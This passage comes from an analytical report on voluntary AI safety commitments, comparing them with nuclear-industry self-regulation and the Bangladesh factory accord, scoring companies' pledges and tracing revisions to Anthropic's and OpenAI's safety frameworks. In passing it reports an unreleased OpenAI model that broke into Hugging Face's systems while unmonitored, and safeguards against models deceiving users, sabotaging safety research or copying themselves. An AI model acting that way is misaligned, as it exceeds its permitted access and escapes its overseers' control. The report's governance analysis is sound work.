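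The storage of coal ash, a toxic waste, offers a rough comparison with nuclear power. When political opposition blocked government rules on storing ash, electricity companies relied on a voluntary plan, and the federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 a dam holding ash failed in eastern Tennessee, releasing more than a billion gallons. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected. Peers, an insurer and a strong regulator watched its reactors, but oversight of its ash was far weaker. This is only one accident, but it suggests that the nuclear industry's good results did not come simply from unusually responsible managers.

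Critics object most to the secrecy. INPO does not publish its plant reports, arguing that staff would be less frank if it did. *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that about 12 times in two years, the NRC had not issued a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the campaign group Public Citizen obtained 56 INPO documents and accused the NRC of failing to address problems described in them. The NRC replied that its assessment of one of the plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio, was in "substantial agreement" with INPO's.

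In 2002 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant turned out to have a football-sized hole in its reactor lid, where leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) describes a leaked report in which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations blamed the company for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other companies might be doing the same. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review relevant experience adequately. So two checkers can agree and still both miss a problem, especially if they share data and assumptions.

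In March 2026 the NRC, the regulator behind INPO, adopted changes that, with related measures, cut its baseline inspection hours by 38 percent. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by the industry's improved performance. Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the NRC's separate decision to phase out the mock attacks it runs to test plants' security. If INPO works mainly because companies fear the regulator, INPO's influence should weaken over the next few years.

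### The Bangladesh factory accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Three weeks later, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Joining was voluntary, but brands that joined accepted legally binding duties for five years, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* explains. If a brand failed to meet those duties, the unions could take it to arbitration, where a private tribunal settles the dispute and courts can enforce its decision.

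The unions used this power against two brands. A tribunal in The Hague let both cases proceed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord's binding arbitration process scores legal win*. One brand settled in December 2017, and the other settled for $2.3 million in January 2018. *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018), by the law firm LALIVE, reports that the unions expected the settlements to secure repairs at more than 200 factories. The brands paid a formal penalty (F in the earlier inequality) but largely avoided the loss of reputation (R) because their names stayed confidential.

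Forty-three brands signed the accord at first, and Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* puts the later total at 220. IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations behind the accord, reports more than 48,000 inspections and a repair rate of 81 percent in *Thirteen years on*. The federation has an interest in presenting its own agreement as a success, but outside observers also found safer factories. Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, calls the gains in building safety dramatic and attributes them largely to the binding terms.

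The evidence that the accord's binding terms caused the gains is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable power to take brands to arbitration. The Alliance also inspected factories and oversaw repairs, and NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* credits both schemes with improving conditions in many factories. Perhaps public outrage and money for inspections mattered more than the contract. But the accord may have pushed the Alliance to do better, in which case comparing the two would understate the value of the binding terms.

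The accord did much less about other problems. Five years on, Devex reported that workers still had low wages and were afraid to complain. Anner found long delays in completing repairs and stalled growth in union membership. The accord did set up an independent complaints system. Workers have filed over 6,000 complaints, according to the International Accord, which now runs the scheme.

The accord has lasted because brands and unions negotiated new agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023. The International Accord describes the current one as legally binding. Neither side could weaken the text alone while it was in force, but brands could leave each time it expired. As with the Soy Moratorium, suppliers had to do much of the work, including fitting the new fire doors.

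### Reasons to expect the features to work for AI

Few companies build the most capable AI models, so their chief executives could meet in one room as easily as the nuclear executives did. The AI companies compete and hold different views, but the nuclear companies were not a close group at first either. According to accounts that Rees collected, each behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island. Their cohesion may have resulted from INPO as much as INPO depended on it.

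AI companies may also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that a major AI accident could damage the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did, so each company has an interest in how carefully the others behave. Trout proposes requiring a few large developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual insurer they own together. The mutual could inspect its members and fund safety research that would benefit them all. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The company did not fund the research but would have an interest in such a market.

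The governments that oversee the leading companies are also far more capable than Bangladesh's river commission, since they can hire specialists, pay for testing and enforce fines. People inside the companies can see breaches that outsiders can't, and an engineer who is in demand elsewhere can resign and speak publicly at less personal risk than a garment worker. Aviation offers ways to make reporting easier. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to separate the reporting of AI incidents from legal liability and have independent bodies investigate them. People are more willing to report a mistake if the report won't be used as evidence against them.

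Other researchers are fairly optimistic about learning from older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers working on domestic safety regulation generally expect existing methods to be adaptable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI for rules on who pays after a disaster. It notes that many objections to nuclear comparisons, such as those based on the central control of weapons, do not apply to power stations.

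### Reasons to expect them to fail

A nuclear plant stays in one place and changes slowly, so its owners can learn a lot from an inspection every two years. AI companies replace their leading models much more often. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) supports using aviation and clinical trials as examples but warns that fast progress makes testing before release a "moving target". It adds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about whether an aircraft is fit to fly. An inspector can count emergency shutdowns or check that a fire door opens, but there is no comparable count of how close a model came to helping someone build a weapon.

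Rivalry is a more serious problem. Most nuclear companies sold electricity in separate areas when they founded INPO, so a company did not lose customers to the others during a shutdown. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival within months. INPO's members also lend one another inspectors and share details of failures, but an AI company that did so might reveal the methods that are its main commercial advantage. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' joint safety body, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO, and notes that antitrust law could limit cooperation.

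The insurance comparison is also weaker than it looks. The nuclear mutual covers damage to the owners' own plants, and a reactor accident can destroy an asset worth billions. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on other people and the company still has the model. Its insurer would have a financial stake only to the extent that the company had to compensate the victims. Nuclear operators had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and it did not prevent the accident.

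It is also unclear who would fill the role of the Bangladeshi unions. Artists can organise to defend a promise about the use of their work, but the possible victims of an AI catastrophe include almost everyone, and most of them don't know which commitments exist. Employees are a partial substitute because they may have seen the breach, but many own shares in the company or depend on it for their careers.

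Even capable governments can rely too much on a company's own experts. In 2011 the National Commission praised American aviation for letting engineers employed by manufacturers approve technical data on the government's behalf. Crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 then killed 346 people, and Congress responded by limiting self-certification and strengthening protection for whistleblowers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the crashes as a warning against relying on manufacturers to certify themselves, and concludes that AI auditors must be independent.

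Some of these obstacles are easier to remove than others. Companies don't need a better science of AI to write specific duties and agree not to change them alone. They could also copy the accord by signing contracts that let customers, employees or a government demand arbitration. Independent checking is harder but possible, at least for facts such as whether a company ran a promised test and whether a second team gets the same result.

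AI companies are less likely to adopt a serious penalty voluntarily than any of the other features, because they compete with each other. INPO's peer pressure worked on companies that needed a federal licence to operate, and even then it was not enough at Peach Bottom until the regulator closed the plant. If no government can stop an AI company from releasing a model, a private institute for AI would probably have much less influence than INPO.

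### Five predictions for AI commitments

These predictions apply the list to AI companies and governments. They were made with some results already known, because scorecards of companies' pledges and several revised safety frameworks were public by December 2026. The predictions about audits and the effects of new laws depend more on future events.

1. Companies will keep promises to do one identifiable thing, such as publishing a document, more often than promises to pursue a general aim, such as improving security. Scorecards that find no difference, after allowing for what companies disclose, would count against this.
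2. When a safety rule threatens to delay an important model, companies will usually loosen or reinterpret the rule before they openly break it. Revisions should cluster around approaching capability thresholds and rivals' releases. Several long delays under unchanged rules would be good evidence against this prediction.
3. Where AI companies choose their own auditors and nobody independently repeats the tests, audit reports will describe fewer serious failures than independent teams find in the same systems. The test requires giving both teams similar access and time, since a team with more of either will probably find more.
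4. When a law with penalties takes over a duty from a voluntary pledge, companies that had ignored the pledge will begin to comply. The improvement will be larger for publishing policies and filing reports than for reducing risks that are hard to measure. If the companies that lagged behind still do nothing a year after the duty takes effect, the prediction is wrong.
5. Governments that sign AI declarations without specific duties will be no more likely to pass binding safety laws or fund testing bodies than similar governments that don't sign. To allow for existing plans, the comparison should exclude laws and budgets announced before the declaration.

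## Scorecards of AI companies' pledges

Several groups now score AI companies on their promises and conduct, and these scores allow a first test of the prediction that companies keep specific promises more often than general ones. OpenAI scored 83 percent in one study and 33 percent in another, mainly because the graders asked different questions.

### Eight promises to the White House

The 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 said they would keep them until laws on the same issues took effect. Read literally, the first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. Wang and colleagues still scored the companies' flagship models and related practices, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

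One of the promises, for example, was to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. A company got the point if its documents identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed because they had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised their teams to block malicious users. Adobe, Anthropic and OpenAI failed. Adobe had set up an AI ethics engineering team, but nothing it published clearly showed that the team had adequate resources or authority.

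Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half of the final scores were passes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The criteria therefore required a good deal of judgement.

The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The averages for the eight commitments were as follows:

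| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research and manage risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
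| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

Anyone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model without the company's safeguards. The paper's abstract reports a lower average score for protecting weights, 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero. The 17 percent counts Palantir as a zero, but the detailed scores give Palantir full marks. Using the detailed scores, the average is 23 percent, with ten companies at zero. The overall average of 53 percent also includes Palantir's points.

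The 92 percent for marking AI-generated content is inflated because many companies got full marks for not making audio or images. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than for any other commitment.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the early signatories already did. The six early signatories that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the highest scores in the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, below the average for the later group. Signing early therefore probably mattered less than being a large developer with the staff to test models and write about it.

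### When a zero means something

A company can score zero because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies can also have good reason to keep their protections for model weights secret, since explaining in detail how they detect disloyal employees might help one avoid detection. But for each of the three indicators on weight security, at least one company got the point, so the others could probably disclose something without helping a thief.

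A score of zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is much better evidence of failure. A company has no reason to keep such a scheme secret, because the scheme works only if outsiders know about it. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment.

Some scores may be too generous, because Wang and colleagues took companies' statements at face value and gave credit for a helpful step even if other conduct undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child sexual exploitation.

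Eight companies had published accounts of what they had done, and the researchers did not always accept them. Meta argued that it had shared information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points for sharing only when it went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Anthropic's account was more useful because it listed each commitment beside the action meant to fulfil it.

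MIT Technology Review had already asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting, and Wang and colleagues' results largely match.

### The Seoul deadline

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

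Four more companies later made the same promise. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, just after the deadline, the list included frameworks from twelve companies, and METR listed the same twelve that December.

| Result | Companies |
| --- | --- |
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
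| Draft by March 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| A related document, but no framework for severe risks across its AI models | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the original sixteen signatories therefore had a framework by March 2025, if xAI's draft counts. Some had published one before they signed, as Anthropic did in 2023. The UK government allowed for this when it announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Like the paper mill that was already below its phosphorus limit, Anthropic did not have to change anything to meet the deadline. Companies that had no framework when they signed are better evidence that a promise with a deadline can change what a company does.

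The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test and got a worse result. It checked the signatories against every part of the promise and concluded that most had fallen short, including Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral, which had not.

Some of the missing companies could argue that they had nothing to report because the commitments apply only to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, but then it is unclear why they signed.

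Companies that missed the deadline do not seem to have come under much pressure for it. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, nearly 16 months after the deadline. By contrast, Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The study was for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit. The criteria covered how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who is in charge. Each criterion was worth up to 100 percent, and a commitment worded "we will" earned more than one worded "we may consider".

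Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. These scores are low partly because the standard is high. AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that nuclear operators developed over decades. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

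Governance had the widest gap between the median score, 20 percent, and the score for the best available practice, 75 percent. Most frameworks did not name an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve did not mention internal audits. A company could fix both problems without any advance in AI research. Measuring risk is harder, and even the best provisions from all twelve companies combined would have scored only 39 percent in that category.

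Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, which conflicts with what the companies agreed in Seoul. A company can therefore publish its framework on time and still leave out the measurable thresholds that others need to hold it to account.

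SaferAI had helped G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were lenient.

The scores measure only the text of the frameworks. A company that ignores its detailed framework will score higher than a careful company with a short one. In July 2025, for example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

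### Grading conduct as well as text

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct too. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies. The 37 indicators included testing, documented harms, whistleblower protection, safety frameworks and plans for controlling much more capable AI. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to control more capable systems.

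Even the leaders had not done some of the more demanding work. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some paid their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had used the model broadly before outside testing finished.

The companies could supply evidence through a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. This was the first time xAI had not responded since the index began.

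The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. The institute did not fix the weight of each indicator, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its views. Companies score better on one by answering its survey, and on the other by endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still keep all its promises.

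### Where the graders disagree

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Text of framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No framework | D− |
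| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

The graders consistently rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead because its framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, based on broader evidence that included safety research. Both rankings may be right, since a company can be good at research and still be vague about its obligations.

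Z.ai broke its Seoul promise to publish a framework, yet it ranks above xAI, which published one, in the index. In the category for frameworks, Z.ai got a D− without having one, and xAI got only a D. The reviewers gave Z.ai some credit for having a safety team and signing safety commitments, and they thought its rating mostly reflected China's regulation of AI companies. The index is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has kept a particular promise, though measuring that is not its main purpose.

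Agreement between the graders is also weaker evidence than it seems. All of them rely largely on what companies publish, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch compiled some of the evidence that the institute's reviewers used. If a large company publishes good descriptions of poor work, all the scorecards could overrate it.

### Which promises companies keep

The White House commitment on public reporting gives the clearest sign that cost matters. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps sell them, and 15 listed uses they considered inappropriate. Only five published safety evaluations, which cost money and may put customers off, and only five published results from attacking their own models. Secrecy explains this difference less easily than it might for weight security, because here the companies had promised to publish. They were allowed to withhold results that would be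 irresponsible to release, but that exception hardly explains why eleven companies published no safety evaluations.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. The companies have kept publishing frameworks, which is much easier than holding back a model.

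It is harder to tell whether companies neglect promises that outsiders cannot see them keep. The low score for protecting model weights fits that idea, but companies with excellent security would also score low if they said nothing about it. Someone would have to inspect the companies to find out which explanation is right. Visibility alone is not enough to make companies keep their promises, since half of them scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, where a failure is easy to see.

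The prediction about specific and general promises gets only mixed support. The specific promise to reward people who report flaws scored 34 percent, well below the 55 percent for the vague promise to research and manage risks to society. But vague promises are also easier to give credit for. Twelve companies got a point for advancing AI safety research, where a modest contribution could be enough. Only two got a point for empowering their trust and safety teams, where the researchers asked for evidence of resources or authority. The scores for vague promises may therefore depend as much on the researchers' standards as on what the companies did.

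The Seoul pledge named a specific document and a deadline, yet six of the sixteen original signatories missed the deadline. This specificity made their failures obvious but gave the companies no additional reason to comply.

Publishing the scores might give them one. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an older index that grades technology companies on users' rights. The study found that campaigners could use the index's results to press for change. The evidence for AI companies is less clear. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the AI Safety Index between December 2025 and July 2026, after publishing a more detailed framework. But legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching at the same time, and may have influenced Meta more than its grade did.

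## How AI companies have rewritten their safety frameworks

Comparing successive versions of a framework is a better way to judge its durability than a scorecard, which covers the framework on only one day. The comparison shows how a company changed its rules as its models came closer to triggering them.

### How a framework works

A safety framework links a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI runs automated tests first and can add slower evaluation by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. At High,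 OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, it needs safeguards even during development and must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

A company can weaken such a rule at any point in the chain. Anyone can see that a company has deleted the word "halt", but it may take a specialist to see that it has moved a threshold or chosen an easier test.

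### What became of Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, said that the company's safety levels implicitly required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). In spring 2025, the policy still required Anthropic to have the necessary safeguards in place before it deployed or stored a model that had passed a threshold, and promised prompt action if the company could not add them immediately. A footnote from October 2024 let Anthropic consider weaker safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, but the general rule was to stop.

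Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that rule. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Under the version of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to delay a model in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
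- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not by itself trigger either promise. For models that have this ability but are not "highly capable," Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections.

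Suppose three rivals have highly capable models, but only two have strong safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead and one rival lacks strong safeguards. One such rival is enough to free Anthropic from its duty to delay, whereas the voluntary agreements that Dawson and Segerson modelled could survive several free riders. Anthropic can still choose to pause, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases.

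Anthropic's main reason is the collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". In a statement reported by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

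The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic can reply that it always reserved the right to revise the policy. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic can change the text this way and still comply with the policy, but the promise did not last, and the company removed it when it was becoming relevant. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) had written that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

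The rewrite also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must still commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only its procedures. A company can pass such a review while its models remain dangerous, just as a chemical company could be certified under Responsible Care while polluting heavily.

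### OpenAI's rival clause

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the rival's release rigorously, and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
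- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 for strength, OpenAI normally requires an 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 4. The first condition might not prevent this, because once one dangerous model is widely available, a second may add little to the total risk. The clause is therefore easiest to use after the worst releases. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra, its first model at the Critical level.

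Another apparent loosening in the same revision was largely a change of labels. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, and Fortune (2025) reported that it would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so it already allowed the release of a high-risk model if safeguards reduced that risk to medium. The new test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, considers its structure more sensible but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

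### Two tests of OpenAI's text

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for hacking. The Midas Project accused it of skipping safeguards against the model acting on its own, for example by deceiving users or sabotaging safety research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the wording of its safety framework was "ambiguous". The company said it needed the extra safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. It admitted it had no definitive test of that ability.

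Both sides can cite the framework. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column that explains the risk. The column listing required safeguards has no such condition, although it requires these safeguards only for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI's reading is possible, but OpenAI published it with the model, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient.

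Astra was a harder case. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. In a recent test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), nobody had been monitoring that model because OpenAI had underestimated it.

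OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also stopped Astra work that did not meet new security requirements. These steps were expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

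It is less clear whether OpenAI fully obeyed its rule. The framework required a halt until the company had specified safeguards for Critical models. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had defined stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks", while some Astra work had continued. OpenAI could argue that this work met the new requirements, and that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient. Astra went on sale two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

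In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the September announcement still linked to the 2025 version. So OpenAI judged its first Critical model under a version that did not specify what safeguards a Critical model should have.

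### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024. In February 2025, two months before OpenAI introduced its clause about rivals, DeepMind added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and extended its safety reviews to some models used only inside the company.

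In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. But a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta's model could therefore stop counting as critical, even without a separate clause about rivals. Meta has since published a more detailed framework.

xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said a revised version would follow within three months. It took six. The company released Grok 4, the model it launched without the usual safety report, in between.

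### Counting the changes

The table lists the main changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made to their safety frameworks. A loosening removes a duty or lets the company do something it had ruled out. A tightening adds a duty or gives somebody else a say. A clarification mainly settles what an unclear rule means. The last column is "yes" if the company was approaching one of its thresholds at the time, even if the change concerned a different one. Anthropic's board approved its changes, while OpenAI's leaders decided on theirs under the oversight of a board committee. Nobody outside either company could veto the changes.

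| Date and company | Before | After | Direction | Threshold near? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Test models every three months | Every six months | Loosening | No |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Ability to survive and copy itself triggers stronger safeguards | Triggers more testing | Loosening | No |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | No threshold for speeding up AI research | Threshold added | Tightening | No |
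| Mar 2025, Anthropic | Define tests for the next safety level in advance | Reconsider thresholds at each upgrade | Loosening | Yes |
| Mar 2025, Anthropic | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Threshold added | Tightening | Yes |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | No allowance for rivals | May reduce safeguards after a rival's release | Loosening | Yes |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Thresholds for persuasion and nuclear risks | No thresholds for either | Loosening | Yes |
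| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Release at "medium" risk or below | Release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk | Clarification | Yes |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | Little on models acting against instructions | Safeguards against this at some thresholds | Tightening | Yes |
| May 2025, Anthropic | Protect models from theft by most insiders | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Loosening | Yes |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Pause if safeguards are missing | Delay in two situations that depend on rivals | Loosening | Yes |
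| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Reports on particular models | Regular reports on overall risk | Tightening | Yes |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic | Unclear what "doubling" AI progress means | Doubling overall progress | Clarification | Yes |
| Apr 2026, Anthropic | Trust has no veto over outside reviewers | Trust approves them and can request a review | Tightening | Yes |
| July 2026, Anthropic | Unclear if steady progress that relies on AI crosses the research threshold | It does not | Clarification | Yes |
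| July 2026, Anthropic | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk report | At least 200 staff see it | Loosening | Yes |
| July 2026, Anthropic | No duty to disclose each redaction | Duty added | Tightening | Yes |

The changes total eight loosenings, six tightenings and three clarifications. Another reader might count the July clarification as a loosening, since it makes the threshold harder to cross. Each change also counts equally in these totals, so ending the promise to pause has the same weight as changing who reads a report. The largest loosening weakened the duty to stop, while all three tightenings in 2026 were to reports and reviews.

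Six of the eight changes that loosened a framework came when a threshold was near, as the prediction about revisions suggests, but so did five of the six that tightened one. The leading companies have nearly always been close to some threshold since early 2025, so timing alone proves little. A company also learns most about a risk as its models approach it, so honest corrections would also cluster near thresholds.

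The May 2025 change is more telling. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its stricter security standard eight days before it first applied that standard, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic says the main danger was many users getting around the model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but the company reached this conclusion just before the old wording would have required it to protect the model from its own staff.

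Anthropic's handling of its promise to pause and OpenAI's reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex rule both fit the prediction that companies would loosen or reinterpret a rule before openly breaking it. Astra is partial evidence against the prediction, because OpenAI accepted a costly delay under a framework it had not yet changed. But the delay lasted only weeks, and the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a strong reason to improve its security whatever the framework required.

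### Missed deadlines and missing computing power

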